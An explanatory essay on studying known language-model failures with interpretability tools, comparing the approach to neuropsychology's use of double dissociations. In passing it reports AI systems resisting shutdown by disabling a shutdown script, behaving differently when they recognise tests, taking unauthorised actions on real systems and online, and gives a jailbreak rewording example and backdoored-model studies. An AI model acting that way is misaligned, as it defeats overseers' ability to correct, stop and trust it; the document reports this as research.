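# Known Model Failures as Targets for Mechanistic Interpretability

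## What the failures are and how researchers look inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose how such a model learns, but they do not write the procedures it uses. Training encodes those procedures in billions of numerical parameters, so a researcher has to decide which behaviour to explain first.

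One policy is to begin with known failures, which are documented errors that anyone can repeat and measure before looking inside the model. Much of the dispute between the policy's defenders and critics is about whether explaining these failures has led to fixes or has only accounted for errors that everyone had already seen.

### Five known failures

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong because the real date is in autumn. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, which means saying that it does not know instead of guessing.

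A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Sometimes rewording the request is enough. For example, a model that refuses to answer "How do I make a Molotov cocktail?" may answer when the user asks how people made them in the past.

Some models make mistakes when comparing two decimals. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to pick the larger of 9.11 and 9.8. It correctly wrote that the whole-number parts match, but then added, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." The layout of the question can also affect the answer. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got the same comparison wrong in a question-and-answer layout and right in a plainer one.

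Another failure is miscounting letters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most models in 2024 counted two r's in "strawberry", which has three. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes a model that correctly spelled the word out letter by letter and still counted two.

The reversal curse is a failure in which a model learns a fact in one direction but cannot use it in the other. In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

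These examples date from 2023 to 2025, several come from small models, and newer models no longer make all of these mistakes.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" can illustrate how they work. The correct continuation is "Austin", and reaching it seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Because the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, the model must have produced any representation of Texas that a tool finds inside it.

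*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied it in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model whose internals anyone can inspect.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the chunks it reads and writes as single units. "Dallas" is one token in Gemma, but other words are split into several. "Strawberry" typically becomes "st", "raw" and "berry", and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model receives only an identifying number for each token, not its letters.

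It looks up a vector for each token, which in Gemma is a list of 2,560 numbers. These vectors then pass through 34 layers. Each layer reads them and adds its own output, and the running vector at each token position is the residual stream. One can picture a grid, with a column for every token and a row for every layer. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the step from one row to the next is

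$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). Since every component only adds, the final vector equals the original one plus the sum of everything that the components wrote. This is why researchers can ask how much a particular component contributed to an answer.

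$\mathrm{Attn}$ is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each token, a head computes a query vector $q_t$ and compares it only with the key vectors $k_{t'}$ at that position and earlier ones. The softmax function turns the scores $q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key, into weights that sum to one. The head then adds a mixture of vectors from those positions, using these weights. The MLP layer ("multi-layer perceptron") transforms the information at each position separately, and researchers often find that these layers supply stored facts. For the Dallas prompt, a natural guess is that MLP layers retrieve Texas at the Dallas token and attention heads then carry information to the last token, "is", where the answer has to appear.

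At the top, the model multiplies the last vector by an output matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. Softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which gives "Austin" a probability of 92%. To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

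Gemma answered only 25 of 46 such questions about US cities correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

### Reading what is present

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the model's vectors. To look for Texas, one would run prompts about many cities, save the vector at the city token after some layer, label each vector with the right state, and fit

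$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b).$$

If the probe then gets the state right for cities outside its training set, those vectors contain the state in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers usually check this conclusion by training a second probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns even in random data. Low accuracy does not prove that the property is absent, since the vectors may contain it in a form too complicated for the probe.

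A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may never use the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses. They add that knowing the information is present is sometimes enough, for instance when the goal is only to detect misbehavior. They describe linear probes that almost perfectly identified the inputs on which a deliberately backdoored model would misbehave.

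The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output matrix to a middle layer's vector as if that layer were the last, computing $W_U h_\ell$, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Across the 25 US questions that Gemma answered correctly, the state first appeared among the top five tokens at layer 22 (the median) when the lens was applied at the city token.

Zahedi and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix recording how small changes at that layer affect the model's final vectors, averaged over many texts. It therefore picks up what a vector will contribute to later tokens as well as the next word it favours. The Jacobian lens found the state from layer 7, so the information was present for about fifteen layers before the logit lens detected it. A wrong state never entered the top five of either lens at that token, so the reading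 is not just a general leaning toward names of states.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what information it uses. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, several of these newcomers asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model used what the lens displayed.

Ablation is the bluntest test: remove a component or a direction and see what changes in the output. A researcher can set an attention head's output to zero or to its average. To remove only a direction $w$, such as one that a probe has found, one subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

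$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Lindsey and colleagues intervened more strongly on the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with features, which are internal directions that stand for recognisable properties, and pushed groups of them below zero. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. With the "say a capital" features suppressed, it produced something other than a capital. Both results fit the two-step explanation. If suppressing the features had changed nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model could still have been using a copy of the information held in another component.

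Activation patching replaces an internal vector instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two closely matched prompts, copies the vector from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect is how much this changes some measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer.

Zahedi and colleagues used a matching prompt about Oakland, whose answer is Sacramento. They copied the vector at the Oakland token over the one at the Dallas token, one layer at a time. This changed the answer through layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the vector at the last token instead had no effect through layer 24 but changed the answer after that. So the information that determines the answer moves from the city to the end of the sentence at about that depth. Patching locates the information well, but it moves everything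 the vector contains and cannot by itself show which part mattered.

### Sparse autoencoders

Breaking a vector into parts requires knowing what the parts are. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that models represent more features in a vector than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder converts a vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that is almost all zeros, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the vector as a sum of the few active features. Training minimises

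$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Given the vector at "Dallas", the autoencoder would return a short list of active features, ideally including one for Texas. The features have no names at first, so researchers or other language models label each one from the passages that activate it most.

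The labels can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its role. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also learn substantially different features. A feature is therefore a candidate part, and researchers again need to intervene to test whether the model uses it.

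### Steering, and the difference between present and used

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the internal vectors while the model runs, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, a lens or an autoencoder. A popular method takes the average vector over prompts that produce one behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that produce another. The refusal direction is the average over requests that a chat model refuses minus the average over requests that it grants, and its strength largely determines whether the model declines a harmful request.

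In the Dallas prompt, Zahedi and colleagues used directions from the Jacobian lens to remove the Texas component at the city token in layer 21 and add a California component four times as large. The top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 92%, to "Sacramento", with 89%. Across 40 pairs of US cities, the same kind of swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never did. Directions from the logit lens worked for only 38% of pairs, so the choice of direction matters a great deal, and a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that the model does not use a concept.

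Texas is also readable at the last token, from about layer 23, and the lens readings there look much like those at the city token. Yet swapping the state at the last token gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas prompt, the swap changed the output to "California", so the edit had an effect, but the model named the state without going on to its capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma works out the capital from the copy of Texas at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token for this. The result covers one small model and one form of question, but it clearly distinguishes information that is readable in a model from information the model uses for a given task.

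Readings can also make a model seem not to use information that it does use. For cities outside the US, the capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which fits a memorised shortcut straight from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city token redirected 98% of answers, so the model responds to the country even if it also uses a shortcut.

### Attribution graphs

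The tools described so far test one place or one direction at a time. An attribution graph is meant to map the whole route from a prompt to an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, introduced the method. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features replace the MLP layers. These features come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output rather than its own input. The researchers then compute how strongly each active feature affects each later one on that prompt, and remove the weak links.

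For the Dallas prompt, the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph is a hypothesis about a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. It needs testing because the replacement model only approximates the original, with explicit error terms for what it fails to capture, and takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

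### Fixes and after-the-fact explanations

A fix is a change that reduces a failure on unseen cases without causing comparable harm elsewhere. Requiring unseen cases excludes memorised answers. In November 2025 the most advanced models answered the plain strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that slight variations still caused errors, and presents evidence that recent models had trained on that question. The condition about harm excludes changes such as making a model always output "I don't know", which, as Kalai and colleagues observe, avoids errors altogether. A fix need not come from interpretability, since better training data may remove a failure without making its mechanism any clearer.

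An after-the-fact explanation fits failures already seen but has neither predicted nor corrected new ones. For example, Gemma's answer of "Florida" for Tampa could be explained by saying that the first step ran and the second did not. The same explanation fits "Switzerland" for Zurich. To be more than an after-the-fact explanation, it would have to predict which other cities will fail, or lead to an edit that produces "Tallahassee" while leaving "Austin" unchanged. The California swap does not meet the second test because, although it demonstrates control over the answer, it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

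When a probe recovers the right answer from a model whose output is wrong, researchers may still not be close to fixing the error. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports errors that mechanistic methods could not correct even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

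## The case for starting from known failures

Interpretability researchers often find it hard to tell whether their work has succeeded. A convincing diagram of a circuit can still be wrong, or correct but useless. The main reason to start from known failures is that they make success easier to check. If the target is an error that anyone can count, researchers can test whether their explanation helped make it rarer.

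Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view after a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders, which it describes in the December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For much of 2024, the team judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's vectors from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for the tool to be useful. A perfect one would have been very valuable but was unrealistic.

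The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on a practical task. It had predicted that a classifier using only a few of their features would work better on unfamiliar data than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Neel Nanda said that autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that plain linear probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

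### What a known failure provides

Besides a measure of success, a known failure often provides matched prompts, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. Activation patching needs such pairs. For the Dallas question, Zahedi and colleagues had to construct a contrasting prompt about Oakland, and the model answered both correctly. In the decimal comparison, changing the layout of the question can correct the answer, so the two layouts form a pair. The cause of the error must lie somewhere in the difference between the two runs, which leaves much less to search.

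Matched prompts can also test an explanation without any access to the model's internals. The Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, and a message warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They then added a statement that shutdown came first. Gemini complied every time. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally with the same wording, so the remedy does not work for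 every model.)

This result supports starting from a failure, but it isn't evidence for the tools of mechanistic interpretability, which the team never needed. Google DeepMind accepts that implication and advises researchers to try prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing before anything more elaborate, and to develop new methods only when those have failed. In a companion piece, it adds that simply getting better data is an "extremely strong baseline" for anyone hoping to improve training by using a model's internals.

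A measurable failure lets researchers compare interpretability methods with other ways of fixing it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers too often compare these methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want to know, for example, whether steering with autoencoder features improves refusals more than a targeted prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better.

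They also argue that some failures deserve attention because they persist in larger models. Their examples are hallucination, bias, the loss of old skills after new training, and vulnerability to adversarial inputs such as jailbreaks. Ordinary evaluations can detect these failures but cannot identify their causes, and on this view even a partial explanation helps by ruling out some possible remedies. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, similarly presents its tool for inspecting models as a way to debug persistent failures, such as errors in comparing 9.8 with 9.11.

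The argument from persistence is stronger for hallucination than for the strawberry question, which the most advanced models answered correctly by late 2025. But persistence alone does not show that developers need an explanation of the mechanism, since a failure may persist because they have not yet tried the right training data.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic argument

The Google DeepMind team wants the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to go well. It therefore recommends that each project have a North Star, the essay's term for an intermediate goal that would contribute to that aim. Because the goal usually concerns future models, researchers also need a proxy task, something they can measure today and whose solution would make them more confident about the goal. This recommendation is narrower than studying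 documented errors.

The essay's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The rate of misbehaviour in these tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey took the difference between the model's internal vectors on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

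Steering may have created some of that misbehaviour instead of uncovering it, if the direction also carried concepts related to acting badly. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check for it. Lindsey's team also found several directions that stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests at all without leading it to blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. A researcher who had measured only whether the model talked about being tested would have stopped too early. Steering made the test informative again but did not improve Sonnet's behaviour.

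The team distinguishes this from applied interpretability, where the whole objective is to solve the real task. A proxy task only provides evidence of progress, and researchers can overfit to it. The team gives the example of a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception. By the same reasoning, miscounting the letter "r" would be a good target only if researchers had some reason to expect the lesson to carry over to more important behaviour. The team is also wary of tiny models such as GPT-2 Small, whose quirks may not appear in larger ones.

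The essay also allows for curiosity-driven research. It suggests exploring freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the discovery is real. The team concedes that the most important scientific insights may come from research with no such deadline, and its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be. They argue that because researchers already find basic science more appealing, the next one to choose a project should probably choose a practical problem. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) credits the pragmatists with tying their work to actual behaviour and data, but finds something missing both in this approach and in the more ambitious attempt to understand networks completely.

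### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now puts more effort into research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two priorities are finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words. Basic science of how models think and generalise remains a priority.

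The shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini's written reasoning revealed its confusion. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading a model's written reasoning will work less often, and researchers will have a greater need for tools that read internal vectors.

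Real incidents are another reason to start from known failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey argues that explaining such cases often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, a natural question for interpretability.

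These incidents matter far more than a wrong decimal comparison, but they are harder to study. An incident becomes a known failure only when someone can repeat it and measure how often it happens. Google DeepMind therefore considers it valuable in itself to find interesting behaviour in real models and distil it into a clean, reproducible setting.

### What makes an insight actionable

Orgad and colleagues define a more formal standard, under which interpretability research is actionable when its insights into a model help people decide what to do about a goal outside interpretability. An insight can be a finding about how a model represents its inputs, an explanation of a mechanism, or a method that clarifies behaviour. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

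The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a team traces a decimal error to a group of features, then corrects it with the same extra training data it would have used anyway. The explanation may be true, but it has not informed an action in this sense.

Orgad and colleagues rate actionability by degree on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action. A statement that the work "could inform safety research" scores low, and an exact procedure scores high. Validation is how well they have tested whether the action helps with anything outside interpretability. An early account of MLP layers as a store of facts scored low on both, but it inspired later methods for editing particular facts in a model, which score high on both. The definition therefore allows for research whose use only becomes clear later, and Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative.

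For actions that change a model's output, the proposed criteria are close to the requirements for a fix. The change should generalise to new settings, leave unrelated abilities intact, and beat standard alternatives such as prompting. But an action does not have to reduce the failure. If a developer can tell from a model's internal vectors that an answer is probably wrong, they can send the question to another system or to a person, so that fewer users see the mistake even though the model still makes it.

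The definition also does not require a failure. One of the paper's examples is a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. So the demand for actionable research only partly supports starting from failures. A failure makes it easy to name an action and test it, but an ability that people would like to acquire can do the same.

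### Fixing, learning and testing tools

People who recommend studying known failures may want to fix them, learn how models work, or test their tools. They often don't distinguish between these motives, although the motives lead to different choices of what to study.

Someone who wants to fix failures should choose one that does harm in models people use and that prompting and better data have not already fixed. Jailbreaks are a good candidate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trial, and hopes that looking inside models might let them "systematically block all jailbreaks". Google DeepMind formed an applied interpretability group with a similar purpose, and advertised for researchers to use models' internals to make systems safer in production. For someone trying to fix failures, the letter-counting error loses most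 of its interest once new models stop making it.

A known failure could remain interesting for years to someone who wants to learn how models work, because an old model that still makes the error can be studied just as well as before. But someone with that goal has no special reason to choose errors over correct answers. The correct answer about Dallas revealed a two-step process quite well. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recommends looking directly at a network's neurons and circuits, studying how they relate, and testing explanations with experiments. When researchers first studied an image model called InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This makes such networks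 attractive to study whether or not they fail at anything.

Research that starts this way can still prove useful. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. That discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

The best target for testing a tool is often a failure that the researchers planted themselves, because they know the correct explanation, which nobody has for a natural failure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into ordinary text. One language model describes a vector, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The researchers tested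 the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those using baseline methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

That model's failure had never harmed a user, and nobody needed to fix it. Planted failures can be too easy to find. Google DeepMind notes that in an earlier exercise, where researchers had to discover a model's hidden goal, a small part of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents. Some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

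Researchers can study hallucination for any of the three purposes, so it is easy to judge a result by the wrong one. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by the Google DeepMind team, used sparse autoencoders to study hallucination and came across features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a particular person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would have abstained, or abstain on a simple question. The team now thinks the project mattered more as evidence that autoencoders can discover unexpected things than for what it revealed about hallucination. The steering would have counted as a fix only if it had reduced false answers to new questions without causing many more abstentions on questions the model could answer.

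## The case from neuropsychology that errors reveal mechanism

Studying a system's errors may help people understand how it works, even if they have no plans to repair it. It is often hard to tell how a system is organised while it is working normally, but a damaged system may fail in a way that only some designs would allow. Cognitive neuropsychologists have relied on this argument since the 1960s, studying people with brain injuries to find out how normal reading, memory and speech work.

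One early case was GR, a patient whom John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described in 1966. A missile had injured the left side of GR's brain. Asked to read single words aloud, GR read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". The leading theory was that readers must convert print into sound before they can reach its meaning. But GR had grasped something of what "guilty" meant without converting it into sound, since "hangman" shares no sounds with it. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosophical defence of neuropsychology, recounts that when Newcombe first mentioned errors of this kind, Marshall told her they were impossible.

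### Single and double dissociations

A patient who does badly on one task and normally on another shows a single dissociation. This is not enough to conclude that the two tasks depend on separate components, because one task may just be harder. Tim Shallice gave the example in 1988 of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. The difference could reflect the difficulty of rare words rather than a separate brain system for reading them.

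In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which patient A is normal on task I and impaired on task II, while patient B, whose injury is in a different place, is impaired on task I and normal on task II. If A failed task II only because it was harder, B should not be able to do it while failing task I. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the requirement that the injuries be in different places, because they wanted to identify components of the mind rather than regions of the brain.

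Teuber called the pattern "conclusive proof", which was too strong. Shallice showed that damage to a single system can produce it if the definition is loose. Suppose both tasks depend on one resource, that damage leaves a patient with an amount $r$ of it, and that performance $P$ never gets worse as $r$ increases. Task I might survive mild damage and then collapse, while task II declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient would then do better on task I and a severely damaged one better on task II. To exclude this, researchers have to compare the patients with each other on each task:

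$$P_{I}(r_A) > P_{I}(r_B) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{II}(r_B) > P_{II}(r_A).$$

The left inequality requires A to have more of the resource than B, and the right one requires the reverse, so no single resource of this kind can satisfy both.

### Two routes from print to speech

The best-known example comes from reading aloud. According to the two-route model, which Max Coltheart did much to develop, a skilled reader can pronounce a word in two ways. The lexical route looks up the pronunciation of the whole word, and the non-lexical route applies general rules for turning letters into sounds. The rules give the wrong answer for an exception such as "pint", and an invented word such as "slint" has no stored pronunciation to look up. Damage to each route should therefore cause different errors:

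| Written word | Lexical route damaged | Non-lexical route damaged |
|---|---|---|
| mint | correct | correct |
| pint | rhymes with "mint" | correct |
| slint | correct | unreadable |

Both patterns occur in patients, and *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives scores for an extreme case of each. KT, who had surface dyslexia, read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB, who had phonological dyslexia, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. If WB did about as well on irregular words as on real words in general, the pair meets Shallice's stricter condition. GR's disorder, deep dyslexia, also involves a failure to convert letters into sounds, together with errors of meaning.

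The two-route model predicts how a patient with a damaged lexical route will mispronounce words that nobody has tested yet, so it is more than an after-the-fact explanation. But it doesn't predict whether such a patient exists. When Coltheart and colleagues turned the model into a computer program, they could reproduce the scores of real patients, but they could also easily produce extreme cases that no clinician has ever seen, with one route completely gone and the other perfect. Coltheart attributes the absence of these patients to how the two routes happen to be arranged in the brain, which the model doesn't describe. That is reasonable, but it means that fewer observations could count against the model.

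### What the inference assumes

Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, set out four assumptions that this reasoning requires. Modularity means that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, and fractionation means that an injury can impair one and spare others. Transparency means that the undamaged components work much as before. In Coltheart's version of transparency, damage can remove parts of the system but cannot add new ones. Universality means that all healthy people have the same components, so one patient's errors are evidence about everyone.

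Caramazza also concluded that researchers should study patients one at a time. Two people with the same diagnosis may have different damage, and their average score may describe neither.

Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviewed all four about thirty years later and judged them still defensible. Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone had objected in 2001 that the search for dissociations takes modularity for granted. They worried that, without a fixed standard for a pure case, researchers can always keep looking for a purer one when a patient's errors don't fit neatly.

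### Double dissociations in networks without matching modules

In *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg (1995) trained one small neural network, on about 3,000 words, to pronounce both exception words like "pint" and pseudowords like "slint". This showed that early two-route theorists were wrong to think no single mechanism could do both. People may still have two routes, but the task does not require them.

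Plaut (1995) then challenged the inference itself in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, using a network that he and Shallice had earlier trained to pronounce forty words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete, such as "tart", and half were abstract, such as "tact". Each meaning was a list of features, averaging 18.2 for concrete words and 4.7 for abstract ones. A direct pathway produced a rough version of the meaning from the letters, and a "clean-up" pathway corrected it.

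When Plaut and Shallice removed 20% of the connections at the start of the direct pathway, the network correctly read, on average, 53% of concrete words and 25% of abstract words. When they removed 70% of the connections leading into the clean-up units, it read 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract words. These averages satisfy Shallice's stricter condition. They also resemble the scores of two patients. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV read 36% and 55%.

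Both of the network's pathways process every word, so it doesn't have the separate modules for concrete and abstract words that the usual reasoning would suggest. Concrete words have more features for the clean-up pathway to work with and come to depend on it, so severe damage to that pathway impairs the reading of concrete words more. Abstract words rely more on the direct pathway.

Bullinaria thinks this result is less damaging than it looks, and that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of word. A neuropsychologist who inferred that the network had two distinct parts would have been right, but wrong about what the parts were for.

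Other critics obtained double dissociations from random damage to a single pathway. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that such cases are just the two tails of a bell curve. In a later study, Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged copies of it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. In 126 copies, irregular verbs were badly impaired and regular verbs nearly intact. One copy showed the opposite pattern. Someone who examined only that copy and one of the 126 would have found a textbook double dissociation.

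Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the test on concrete and abstract words with a simpler network and a hundred simulated patients. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually impaired performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some patients were more impaired on concrete words.

Results like these may depend on the size of the network. In a small network, a single unit can matter so much that losing it has odd effects. Bullinaria found that when networks had many more units than the task required, damage consistently impaired irregular words more than regular ones, and the opposite pattern disappeared. The exception was when the irregular words were much more frequent, since frequency also protects a word from damage.

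### What the defenders still claim

Davies accepts that double dissociations don't logically imply separate modules, and denies that cognitive neuropsychologists ever needed them to. Like other scientists, they look for the best available explanation. If $D$ is a double dissociation, $T_2$ a theory with two components and $T_1$ a theory with one, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

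$D$ favours two components whenever it is more likely under $T_2$ than under $T_1$, even if other evidence still makes $T_1$ more probable overall. From Plunkett and Bandelow's counts, Davies estimates $P(D \mid T_1)$ at about 1.3 in a million. Estimating $P(D \mid T_2)$ the same way would require running the experiment on a two-route network. Davies's estimate also applies to two damaged networks picked at random, whereas neuropsychologists tend to write up their most striking patients, so misleading pairs should appear in journals far more often than the estimate suggests.

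Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to a problem they had first analysed in 1988. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) take from the 1988 analysis a stronger pattern called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise and fall together across some conditions but move in opposite directions across others. No single process that affects each task in a consistent direction could produce both, so there must be at least two processes, though the pattern does not show what they are. Chater (2003), a critic of the method, concludes that researchers must judge each link between a deficit and a theory on its merits, alongside other evidence. In practice, this is close to Davies's position.

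### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this kind of reasoning on a computer chip. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game.

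Some of these transistors help carry out simple operations such as addition, which only one game happened to need at that point. A neuroscientist might wrongly have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". The experimenters had a complete wiring diagram and could observe every transistor, so more data would not have helped. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (1991) had drawn a similar conclusion from damage to a simple electrical system, arguing that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules even when it has some.

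Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's standard that someone understands a radio when they can fix a broken one. A list of vital transistors doesn't meet this standard. It might help someone find the faulty part, but not work out what the part does or build a substitute.

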